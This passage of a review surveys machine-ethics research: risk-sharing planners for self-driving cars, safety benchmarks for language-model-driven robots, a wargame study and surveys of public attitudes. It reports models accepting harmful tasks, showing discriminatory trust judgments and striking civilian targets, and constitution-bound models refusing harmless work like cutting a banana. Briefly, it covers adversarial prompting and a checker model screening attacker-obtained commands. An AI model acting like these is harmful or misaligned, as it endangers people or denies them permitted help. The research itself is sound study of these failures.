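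The two sides are closer than they seem, because a manufacturer chooses for a whole fleet. Thoma (2021), in *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf*, argues that risky choices look different in aggregate. Suppose a way of overtaking has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a cyclist. One driver might reasonably ignore the danger, but the designers of a fleet that overtakes this way ten million times a year should expect about 100 deaths. They won't know who will die, but they are still choosing between cyclists' lives and passengers' time.

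Dilemmas are a poor guide to how a car should usually drive, but they are a useful test of any formula meant to share risk fairly. A European Commission expert group treats them as the limiting case of risk management, where harm to someone becomes almost certain.

### A formula for sharing risk

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) turned this idea into a working program. The program generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk each would impose on every road user. It sets aside the paths that exceed a limit on acceptable risk, scores the others and selects the one with the best score. The car follows that path for one time step, and then the program repeats the process.

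The program defines risk as probability times severity:

R = p × H

Here *p* is the probability of a collision, which the program calculates from a neural network's predictions of where other road users will go. *H* is the harm to a person on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the likelihood of serious injury in American crash records. *H* depends on the speeds and masses of those involved, the angle and place of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. The team deliberately left out age, gender and damage to property. Since the danger changes along a path, the program takes the highest value of *R* for each person.

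It then combines four principles in a cost function:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The weights *w* determine how much each principle counts. For *n* road users, the terms are:

- J_B, total risk: the sum of everyone's risks, divided by *n*.
- J_E, equal treatment: the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs.
- J_M, protection of the worst off: the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
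- J_R, responsibility: the sum of each person's risk multiplied by that person's share of responsibility *r*, divided by *n*.

(The published formula for J_R omits the division by *n*, but the team's description requires it. Without it, the car could favour paths that put a responsible person in more danger.)

The fifth principle caps acceptable risk. If overtaking a line of cyclists would exceed the cap, the car stays behind them. When every path exceeds the cap, the program ignores comfort and journey time, which it normally includes in the cost function, and minimises J_risk alone.

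Minimising total risk can be unfair, so it has to be combined with the other principles. Goodall gives the example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists and picks the one wearing a helmet, who is likely to be hurt less. Geisslinger and colleagues' harm formula leaves out helmets, but it predicts less injury for people in heavier vehicles, so minimising total risk would still tend to steer the car towards them. The team might accept this result, since it assigns heavy vehicles a little extra responsibility for the danger they bring to the road.

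Responsibility is the most doubtful of the principles. The program works out where each person could legally go, and may hold a person responsible for a collision outside that area. If someone has *r* = 0.5, only half of their risk counts toward the total. This is partly meant to discourage people from running in front of cars that they know will stop. But the team admits that the program cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. And because the program ignores age, it would discount the risk to a six-year-old chasing a ball as much as the risk to an adult.

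### Two paths past a cyclist

In a hypothetical example, a car with one passenger can overtake a cyclist on either of two paths. Path A keeps well away from oncoming traffic but passes close to the cyclist. Path B gives the cyclist more room.

| | Path A | Path B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 0.02 | 0.05 | A |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.06 | 0.04 | B |
| Total risk | 0.08 | 0.09 | A |
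| Difference between them | 0.04 | 0.01 | B |
| Highest individual risk | 0.06 | 0.05 | B |

A has the lower total risk, but B shares risk more equally and better protects the worst off. If nobody is to blame and the three principles have equal weights, the scores are 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.14 for A and 0.045 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.105 for B, so the car takes B, which has the lower score. (The first number in each sum is the total risk divided by two.) The car would take A only if its designers gave total risk more than eight times the weight of each of the other principles. A cap of 0.055 would rule out A before the comparison, while a cap of 0.045 would rule out both, and the car would then wait behind the cyclist if that was safe enough.

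This calculation measures the worst-off person by risk, whereas Geisslinger and colleagues use harm alone, regardless of its probability. This can reverse the result. Suppose the cyclist has a 10% chance of suffering harm of 0.6 on path A and a 5% chance of suffering harm of 0.8 on path B, perhaps because the car passes faster. The risks are the same as before, 0.06 and 0.04. If the passenger's possible harm is smaller on both paths and γ is 1, the total is now 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.6 = 0.68 for A and 0.045 + 0.01 + 0.8 = 0.855 for B, so the car takes A.

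The principles can have unequal influence even when their weights are equal. Harm is usually a much larger number than risk, so it can outweigh the other terms unless the designers reduce it by raising the exponent γ. Few members of the public would guess that how closely a car passes them could depend on this exponent.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some were recordings of real traffic, and the team had designed others to be dangerous. They compared their planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They gave all the ethical principles equal weight except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

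Both planners that accounted for risk reduced it for everyone. Among the 100 highest risks, the ethical planner put pedestrians, cyclists and other road users in much less danger than the selfish one did, and the car's passengers in slightly more. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the most risk, because a collision hurts them more.

The crashes are weaker evidence, because the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The team attributes this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. That may be right, but a planner that shares out estimated risk fairly is of limited use if people suffer the same injuries.

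Geisslinger and colleagues propose no final values for the weights or the cap. They want a social consensus, but they also think it is important to let users choose. These aims conflict because a passenger who could adjust the weights would decide how much danger to impose on cyclists, who would have no say. The team notes that passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them whatever the risk to others.

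In Moor's terms, the planner is an explicit ethical agent, but it does not evaluate whether its weights are right. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) argues that a car doesn't need to. It rejects what it calls the standard view of machine ethics, that machines must simulate human moral reasoning, and requires only that a car's decisions match the moral expectations of its users or of society. Geisslinger's planner fits this aim quite well, because people decide how much each kind of danger matters and the car does the calculations, which no person could do in time.

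### Risk from the other driver's seat

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that earlier planners, including Geisslinger's, estimate risk only from the automated car's perspective, so they miss the difference between what the car detects and what other drivers see. For example, an automated car might overtake a driver through her blind spot and pull in ahead of her. Its sensors have tracked her throughout and there is enough room, but she sees the car only at the last moment.

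Their planner makes two estimates for each encounter, one from the car's perspective and one from the other road user's. The second accounts for how uncertain the other person is likely to be about what the car will do. An egoistic version minimises the first estimate, an altruistic version the second, and a collective version their average.

Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that Geisslinger's planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. This seems wrong, because the planner's harm formula gives the lighter vehicle the larger change in speed and treats pedestrians and cyclists separately. The point about uncertainty is stronger, because a surprised driver may brake or swerve, so even a manoeuvre with enough room can be dangerous.

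The team tested the versions in 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where traffic merged, and 65 taken from recordings of an American highway. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one reduced the risk cost for every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic version did worst overall, which suggests that a car that sacrifices itself whenever it can is not a good model for ethical driving. This version put the car at considerable risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective version did.

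Considering other people did not always make the car more cautious. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path well, and waited for a larger gap when they could not. This is sensible if the car correctly estimates how uncertain the other drivers are about its path. But the researchers set that uncertainty by hand at low, moderate or high, because methods for predicting it are still at an early stage. On a real road, a car that overestimated how clearly a driver had seen it could take the narrow gap when it should have waited. The other simulated vehicles also kept to fixed paths whatever the car did, so the tests could not show whether a startled driver would swerve.

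### Learning to keep risk low

Both of these planners score possible paths as they drive. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, instead trained a program called EthicAR by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. EthicAR received rewards for making progress, keeping to a suitable speed and arriving, and penalties for collisions. It also had to keep a separate score for ethical risk below a set limit. That score used three of Geisslinger's principles: total risk, equal treatment and protection of the worst off.

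Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so a program that learns equally from all its experiences learns little about them. Li and Okhrin therefore made their program return more often to the experiences it had predicted least accurately, including the high-risk ones. They trained it in a simulator on 1,300 scenarios recorded by the self-driving company Waymo and tested it on 75 others. For comparison, they also trained a selfish version, whose cost included only the car's own risk, and a standard program with no risk cost. These are the average risks with the strictest cost limit, 0.6, which did not apply to the standard program.

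| Program | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Selfish | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Most of the improvement for other people had already appeared in the selfish version, because a car that avoids collisions to protect itself also avoids hitting others. The ethical cost reduced their risk further, but results varied so much between scenarios that testing 75 of them leaves the size of this extra benefit uncertain. A program given an ethical goal may not learn to meet it. When Li and Okhrin used a simpler learning method with the same limit, the ethical version was worse for others than the selfish one, at 0.213 compared with 0.158.

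Li and Okhrin also suggest that protecting others makes the car itself safer. This was true at the two stricter limits they tried, but at the loosest limit the risk to the car was lower in the selfish version (0.025 compared with 0.031).

In one test scenario, similar to the invented example above, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard program tried to overtake and left the cyclist very little room. Two partial versions of EthicAR made similarly risky attempts, but the full version stayed behind the cyclist. The standard program and the full version both had rewards that penalised hitting a cyclist more than hitting a car, so the ethical cost probably made a difference.

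However, to estimate the risk to pedestrians and cyclists during training, Li and Okhrin used the paths those people had actually taken, with some random error added. A real car wouldn't know those paths in advance and would have to predict, for example, whether a cyclist was about to swerve round a pothole.

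## Tests of robots whose behaviour is learned

The Andersons' medicine robot follows clauses that people can read, but a neural network has no such clauses. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs fit the examples, and nobody can tell from those numbers what a robot will do when a patient refuses her medicine. The designers have to find out by testing the robot, as Li and Okhrin tested their driving program.

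Tests give designers only limited evidence of how a robot will behave in use. Suppose a care robot handles 300 test refusals without a mistake. If those were a random sample of the refusals it will meet, its designers could be 95% confident only that it errs less than about 1% of the time. At 50 refusals a day, a 1% error rate would mean a mistake every two days on average. In practice the tests are rarely a random sample, because someone writes them before the robot has worked anywhere.

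### How a language model chooses an action

A language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a passage continues, and a vision-language model can take in images too. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, explain how a method called SayCan uses such a model to control a robot. Engineers list the actions the robot can perform, each with a short description such as "go to the table". The program calculates how probable the language model finds each description as a continuation of the user's instruction. It multiplies that by the robot's chance of completing the action, and the robot performs the action with the highest score:

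score = p(description | instruction) × p(success | robot's state, description)

In an example with invented numbers, a patient complains of a headache. "Fetch the painkillers" has a probability of 0.5, but the cupboard is stiff and the robot opens it only 40% of the time, so the score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. "Call the nurse" scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot calls the nurse. If somebody oils the hinge and the robot's success rate rises to 90%, fetching the painkillers scores 0.45, and the robot does that instead of calling the nurse. The formula does not account for whether the patient ought to have painkillers. Any ethical sense the robot has must come from the patterns in text that produced the probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3.

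### Whom the robot trusts and whom it rescues

Azeem and colleagues studied that first number by assuming the robot could perform every action equally well. They wrote prompts for tasks that roboticists had already worked on, inserted descriptions such as "a blind person" or "a German person", and compared the probabilities. They used two models, GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Mistral 7B.

When used to decide how far a factory robot should trust a fellow worker, GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind, mute and paralysed people. For an office-cleaning robot, it predicted a dirty room for a "Gypsy" occupant but not for a Romani one, although the two words name the same group. Mistral put the probability that a Palestinian, Muslim or Middle-Eastern person was a high security risk at 0.7 or more. When a robot needed help to cook dinner, GPT-3.5 nearly always chose a non-disabled person, even when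 the other person's disability was irrelevant to cooking.

The models also ranked people for rescue, which is clearly a moral role. GPT-3.5 gave low priority to white, able-bodied and cisgender people. Azeem and colleagues consider this mostly positive, because other groups are often more vulnerable in disasters. But the ranking is hard to defend for any particular victim. A white man with a crushed leg needs help at least as much as his uninjured neighbour, and the prompt contained no information about injuries.

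No robot moved in these tests, the researchers put the personal characteristics into the prompts on purpose, and both models are now old. A careful engineer could keep these characteristics out of the prompt, but a robot that talks to people or watches them through a camera may learn them anyway. The Romani example is the most worrying, because the choice of one word changed the prediction and no designer would have thought to write a rule about it.

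### Instructions that a robot should refuse

The same team then gave language models 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and taking away someone's mobility aid. Some were also impossible, such as sorting people into criminals and non-criminals by their appearance. The prompt described each task in terms of objects to move and messages to send, without naming the crime. The models rated how feasible each task was and, in one version, whether it was acceptable. Azeem and colleagues treated a single wrong rating as proof that a model was unsafe, much as engineers ground an aircraft if a critical part fails in an early test. Every model failed. The tasks that models accepted included taking away people's mobility aids.

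This is a sensible standard for deciding whether to release a general-purpose robot, but a poor one for comparing robots, because one bad rating counts the same as 31. Refusing an ordinary task, such as making coffee, counts as safe, so a robot that refused everything would pass despite being useless.

Later tests use simulated homes and report results as rates. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), SafeAgentBench contains 750 household tasks, 450 of them hazardous, and the agents it tested rejected only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. AGENTSAFE, which *From bits to atoms* (2026) lists among the current benchmarks, arranges 8,100 hazardous instructions under Asimov's three laws and tests perception, planning and execution separately. Some models that perceived the scene well still rejected almost none of the instructions, so poor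 perception did not explain their failures. On a third benchmark, IS-Bench, prompting agents to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* notes that such tests are still mostly run in household simulators. A good score in a simulated kitchen is weak evidence of how a robot will behave in a hospital ward, where there are oxygen lines, confused patients and visitors who give it orders.

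### Rules written in English

In 2009 roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English. Engineers can now put English rules at the top of a language model's prompt. Google DeepMind's researchers call such a list a constitution. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues had a model write the rules and built a set of tests, the ASIMOV benchmark, to compare them (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025).

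The researchers started with ordinary photographs from homes and offices. One model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and another edited the picture to show it. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules to prevent the bad ones. One rule forbids the robot to point a running chainsaw at any living being. To amend a rule, a model generates a situation in which following the rule would be wrong, then rewrites the rule to fit. For example, Asimov's first law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

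The benchmark also draws on American hospital records of injuries and on invented dilemmas. In each test, the model judges whether an instruction is undesirable or, if it has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. Its score is how often it agrees with human labels. In a second, "adversary" mode, the model is prompted to treat good as bad and bad as good while still keeping to its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

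| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 128 generated rules | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Sermanet and colleagues report a headline figure of 84.3% for the last constitution, averaged over the two modes, compared with 58.6% for no constitution. Most of that gap comes from the adversary mode, in which a model without rules has nothing to stop it from answering wrongly. In normal use the best of these constitutions added about four percentage points, though that comparison is uneven because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question. With the long constitution, the model's answers still differed from people's on about one instruction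 in eight.

Sermanet and colleagues value constitutions partly because designers can read the principles in them, but the highest-scoring one is about as long as a short novel. Even after reading it, designers could not be sure what the robot would do, because the model still has to interpret the rules. In a live trial, the model objected to cutting a banana because its rules protected fragile items. It also refused to let anyone cut an egg, which it classed as a living thing. One generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues want people to edit the rules for each workplace, and they warn against relying on these constitutions where safety has to be guaranteed.

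They also tried a separate model as a checker, similar to Arkin's governor. They gave it seven dangerous driving commands that attackers had got from another model, including one to hit a pedestrian. The checker caught all seven with some constitutions, but it did equally well with no constitution and a carefully worded prompt. It caught five with a version of Asimov's laws. Seven cases are too few to rank the methods. A checker also needs reliable information about the world, because "deliver this cake" looks harmless even if the box contains a bomb.

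### Hazards in words, pictures and video

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues built a second version of the benchmark in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). One of its cases comes from a hospital report about a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, judge how severe it would be, and say whether telling the grandmother at once would reduce the risk.

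GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They were less reliable about what to do, and the best models judged the effect of an action correctly only 74% of the time. All the model families recognised risks less accurately in video than in text. In another test, models received a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and had to point to objects it could safely handle. They broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller models usually did worse, but robots often need a small, fast model on board.

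Companies have since replaced all three models, so the scores are probably out of date. The selection of cases is a more lasting problem. Jindal and colleagues had five people label each written scenario and discarded those on which the raters disagreed. The remaining scenarios fairly test whether a model can identify obvious dangers, such as a toddler swallowing pills. But they exclude situations in which reasonable people differ about what to do, which is where designers expect robots to need ethical judgment.

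### Language models choosing targets

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested models of the kind armies are considering as advisers to commanders. The models did not control weapons, but they chose targets, so the tests are relevant to Arkin's hope that machines could follow the law of war better than frightened soldiers.

In each simulation, one language model plays all six unnamed countries in an air conflict. Each country picks three actions a turn from a list of 30, over 14 turns. Fifteen are strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as railway stations, and five on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, divided among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

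He measured legal risk by counting civilian strikes, which appear to break the law outright, and dual-use strikes, which may be lawful. To measure harm, he gave every civilian or dual-use target an expected number of casualties, averaged from three real attacks. A bridge counts as 5 casualties and a hospital as 210. The last two columns show the average expected casualties for the strikes a model chose early and late in the conflict.

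| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Casualties per strike, turns 1–4 | Casualties per strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | 67% | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about 33% | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 17% | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

The number of civilian strikes varied little by region but depended on the model. Llama 3.1 was clearly worse than Gemini 2.5, while GPT-4o's average was not statistically distinguishable from that of either. All three models chose more harmful targets as the conflict went on, though nobody supposes that they were frightened or angry.

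The models avoided most civilian targets. Six countries each took three actions on each of 14 turns, making 252 choices in total, and a program choosing at random would have struck about 42 civilian targets. But nobody ordered the models to attack a refugee camp, and the list identified it as a refugee camp, so a failure of perception does not explain the attack. A filter that forbade five targets would have blocked every civilian strike. Here a fixed rule would have been safer than learned judgment, though it could not have settled the dual-use cases, which require somebody to weigh military advantage against civilian harm.

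Drinkall acknowledges that he may have encouraged aggression by making half of the available actions strikes, and that he had no human players to compare with the models. Without human players, the results cannot test Arkin's comparison. The models were also ones that companies sell to the public, and an army might retrain such a model before using it.

### Teaching a robot reasons

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), Lisa Dargasz proposes a way to make part of what a robot learns readable again. Dargasz describes a simulated robot that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. People may fall into the river, or the robot may knock them in, and they drown unless the robot rescues them.

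The robot learns to make deliveries by trial and error, but it learns its moral reasons from a "moral judge", a person or group with authority to correct it. At first it passes a drowning person and carries on with its delivery. The judge tells it that it had a reason to help, and it adds a rule that a person in the water creates a duty to rescue. Later feedback can add another rule, that a person on the bridge creates a duty not to push anyone off, and can tell the robot which duty comes first when it cannot fulfil both:

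person in water → rescue; person on bridge → do not push; rescue > do not push

These duties then limit what the robot does. It can treat the ban on pushing as a constraint and use a "shield" to block any movement that would break the ban. A duty to rescue requires action, so the robot sets the parcel aside and hands control to a network trained for rescues. In Dargasz's first experiments, the prototype learned its reasons from feedback and acted on them.

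The list of reasons is short and easy to inspect, like the Andersons' clauses, and a designer can correct one entry without retraining the rest. The demonstration is still modest, because Dargasz's moral judge was a program with fixed rules, so the robot learned only what somebody had already written down. The ordering of duties shown above would also let the robot push one person off the bridge to reach another. Dargasz thinks this reasoning is arguably sound. A robot that learned it from its judge would be working as intended, even though many people would call the push a serious wrong.

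The robot also learns about each kind of emergency only after getting one wrong. In a simulation, the judge can let somebody drown and correct the robot afterwards. A hospital would have to finish this training before the robot met any patients, so it would depend on whoever built the simulation to have anticipated the right emergencies.

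## Experiments and surveys on what people expect of robots

People may not want a robot to act on its duties, even if it has learned them well. Designers such as Wiegel hope that robots' ethical reasoning will persuade people to accept them. According to the Great Bend Tribune, a Kansas newspaper, the Andersons think ethical robots could ease some of the fear that films such as *The Terminator* have spread.

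To test directly whether ethical reasoning makes people trust a robot, researchers could let them live with two robots that behave equally well, one that reasons about ethics and one that follows fixed rules, and see which they trust more. In the main experiments, which are simpler, people read a short story about an imaginary machine, or about a person in the same position, and then rate the decision or whoever made it. The results show quite a lot about what people want robots to do, but much less about whether ethical reasoning would make people trust them.

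### Should a machine decide at all?

Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), asked people in the United States and Canada about life-or-death decisions. In most of their online experiments, each participant read about either a human or a computer and rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that human or computer to make the decision.

In the medical story, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably never walk again. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer decides to operate. In the military story, a drone over Baghdad finds a man in a crowded suburb who matches the description of a known terrorist, and either a colonel or a computer decides to fire. The driving story describes only who will make life-or-death decisions in a new model of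 car.

| Decision | People recruited | Human | Computer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, no outcome given | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Operation, Jason dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| Operation, Jason recovers | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Strike misses the terrorist and kills four children | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| Strike, half the stories ending well and half badly | 485 | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 |

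Participants preferred the human every time, even when the computer's decision cured the boy. The doctor and the computer made the same choice with the same result, so a fear that computers choose badly cannot fully explain the preference. Even the doctor scored below the midpoint of 3 when the boy died, so part of the computer's low score probably reflects doubts about risking a child's life without his parents' consent.

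Bigman and Gray explain the results by proposing that people want moral decisions to come from a complete mind, one that can both think and feel. In a similar experiment on parole, participants rated a supercomputer's capacity to feel at 1.20 out of 5 and a human committee's at 3.70. Feeling also mattered when a human made the decision. People rated a colonel 3.24 for deciding on a drone strike when the story described him as highly capable of feeling, and 2.76 when it did not.

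Bigman and Gray played people a recording in which the medical computer spoke expressively and claimed to have emotions. Ratings of its capacity to feel rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptance of its decision rose only from 2.29 to 2.43. They suspect that the voice made some listeners uneasy. The recording may also have been a weak test, since even 1.95 is a very low rating. Either way, the result should worry designers of explicit ethical agents, which weigh duties without feeling anything.

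More people accepted a computer's involvement when a doctor stayed in charge. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's operation, 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 a doctor alone and only 4 the computer alone. This supports Susan Anderson's recommendation to start with programs that advise.

Most people would also let the computer decide if it clearly performed better. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% did. But this preference depended on comparing the two directly. In another version, each person rated one decision-maker after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. Raising the computer's success rate from 75% to 95% made no significant difference to its ratings. Pollsters might therefore find the public opposed if they ask whether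 computers should make surgical decisions, but in favour if they ask people to choose between two success rates.

Bigman and Gray acknowledge that their participants judged decisions about strangers. They also acknowledge that they did not test decisions with no moral content, so people may dislike letting computers decide important things in general. There is also some evidence from choices rather than ratings. Bigman and Gray report that Gogoll and Uhl found people preferred to delegate decisions in economic games to humans.

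### Different blame for the same choice

People have clear views about what a robot should do in a dilemma, even if they may not want it to face one. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments with 316 people in total. They used a version of the trolley problem in which a person or a robot could sacrifice one person to save four, or do nothing and let the four die.

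Participants expected the robot more strongly than the person to sacrifice the one, and blamed it more than the person for doing nothing. They generally thought a person was allowed to make the sacrifice, but still blamed him more for it than for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found this difference between humans and robots again in three further studies. The robot's appearance also mattered. *Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023) summarises research in which people blamed a mechanical-looking robot less for sacrificing one person than for doing nothing.

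This makes it harder to build a robot that behaves "as if" it were a good person, which is how Allen and colleagues described the engineering task. People might blame a robot more for holding back than for acting, even where a decent person would hold back. Engineers who want people to approve of their robot would need to study what people expect of robots rather than simply copy what people expect of each other.

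It is less clear what people mean when they say that a robot deserves blame. They may mean that the robot is at fault, or that its makers are. A rating scale does not distinguish the two, although the difference is important to critics such as Bryson, who fear that blaming robots will let their makers escape responsibility. The dilemma is also remote from the work of a care robot, which is much more likely to face a patient who refuses to take a tablet.

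### Refusing to fire

In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz compared how people morally judge artificial agents and humans in a national security dilemma. Across three studies, people seemed to apply the same norms to both but blamed them to different degrees.

*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in Malle's work on lethal strikes, people blamed a human pilot more for cancelling a strike than for launching it. They blamed an AI less than the pilot for disobeying the same order. This difference shrank when both were free to decide for themselves, so orders seem to explain much of it. Malle's explanation is that people see a soldier as part of a chain of command and think breaking it is wrong in itself, but see a machine as less bound by it.

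Together with Bigman and Gray's results, this suggests that people do not want a computer to order a strike but are fairly forgiving if it refuses to carry one out. They may therefore be more willing to accept Arkin's ethical governor, which can only block attacks, than the rest of the weapon, which has to propose them.

Experiments like these cannot show how many citizens of any country would support autonomous weapons or want them banned. People's answers would probably depend on how the weapons were described. In Bigman and Gray's larger drone study, approval averaged 2.37 when the strike killed four children and 3.08 when it killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to civilians. A poll that mentioned dead civilians could get different answers from one that mentioned captured terrorists. Telling respondents whether a human was able to call off the attack could also change their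 answers, since many of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted a doctor to make the final decision about Jason.

### The nurse and the refused medicine

Laakasuo and colleagues studied a choice much closer to those that care robots might face. In their story, set in 2035, a patient refuses medicine, and a doctor has ordered the nurse to make sure the patient takes it because missing it might be dangerous. The nurse, who is either a woman or a robot, has information suggesting that the medicine is not absolutely necessary. The nurse either gives it by force or disobeys the doctor. Participants then rated the nurse's conduct from 1 to 7 on ten statements, such as that it was morally right or that it was inhumane.

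In the first experiment, with 135 visitors to a library in Espoo, Finland, a robot nurse that used force scored about one point lower than a human nurse who did the same. People rated the two about equally when they respected the patient's refusal. Laakasuo and colleagues repeated this in three larger experiments, with 981, 268 and 500 people, varying whether the nurse was good at the job, whether the patient happened to die the next day, and whether the doctor was an AI. People still rated the robot lower for using force, though the gap was usually smaller than in the first experiment. They approved most of a robot nurse that defied an AI doctor.

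These findings qualify Bigman and Gray's. People can think that a machine shouldn't make a decision and still judge the decision it makes to be a good one. Laakasuo and colleagues compare this to a child forced to make a grave choice. We might judge the child leniently and still think that nobody should have left the choice to a child.

Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of moral principles. This doesn't show that people want robots to reason ethically, because the story described only what the robot did, not how it decided. A robot with a fixed rule against giving medicine by force would have received the same ratings. It was also fairly easy to side with the patient, because the medicine was not essential. People might want the nurse to be firmer with a patient who was about to die or who was too confused to understand.

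Laakasuo and colleagues report that Vanderelst and Willems found some evidence that people generally object when a care robot overrides a patient, but that it matters what the robot does and how ill the patient is. The robot's actions ranged from asking again to giving medicine by force, and the patients' conditions from mildly impaired sight to acute schizophrenia. The Andersons' robot is meant to take such differences into account when it decides whether to remind a patient or notify a doctor.

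Laakasuo's team also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, about a robot nurse that medicates a patient by force. Many were so upset by the patient's loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Some thought a human nurse would be worse, because she would know what she was doing. Others would have preferred a human nurse because they could ask for her reasons or appeal to her sympathy. An 85-year-old man said he trusted a person more than a robot because a person was "a mammal like me". A robot that could explain itself, as Winfield wants, would address some of these worries, but not this man's preference for a fellow mammal.

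### Approval without trust

Soares and colleagues removed the use of force from the story. They recruited 524 people, mostly Brazilian or Portuguese, through social networks and acquaintances. In their version, a patient at home who has no cognitive problems refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. A human or robot nurse explains why the medicine matters, then either accepts the refusal or tells the patient she will have to take it. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7, for human and robot nurses together.

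| Rating | Nurse accepts the refusal | Nurse overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warm | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competent | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthy | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Soares and colleagues found that people rated the human nurse as warmer than the robot and more responsible for her decision, but no more competent or trustworthy. People also found her conduct no more acceptable than the robot's. The researchers had expected her to score higher on everything. The robot in this story only told the patient that she must take her medicine, while Laakasuo's robot forced medicine on the patient. That may be why the results differed, since a machine using force on a patient is frightening. Differences between the countries or the questions could also explain it.

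People approved more of the nurse who respected the refusal but trusted her slightly less, perhaps because they took the other nurse's firmness as a sign that she knew the medicine mattered. The difference in trust was only about a quarter of a point, and "trustworthy" here meant reliable, sincere and honest, which is not the same as being someone you would want at your own bedside. Still, the result is awkward for designers, because if behaving more ethically made people trust a robot more, the scores should have gone the other way. Soares and colleagues add that Laakasuo's team had found no difference in trust between nurses who respected the refusal and nurses who overrode it.

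Winfield expects trust to grow over time, and neither result rules this out. A patient who has seen a robot respect her wishes fifty times knows far more about it than someone who has read one paragraph about it.

Critical care nurses interviewed for *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability* accepted robots only if they were supervised, limited and accountable to nurses. One nurse would not let a robot give medicine for now, though he might later under his supervision. Another would not leave a patient alone with a robot because the patient might be frightened. Several were especially cautious about children, for whom a small mistake could be fatal.

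These conditions make sense in intensive care, but a robot that is allowed to enter a room only when a nurse is there would do little to relieve a shortage of carers.

### Cars that other people should buy

In 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked how self-driving cars should behave when somebody has to die. According to Bigman and Gray's summary of the result, people want a car to save as many lives as possible unless they are in it themselves, in which case they want it to save them.

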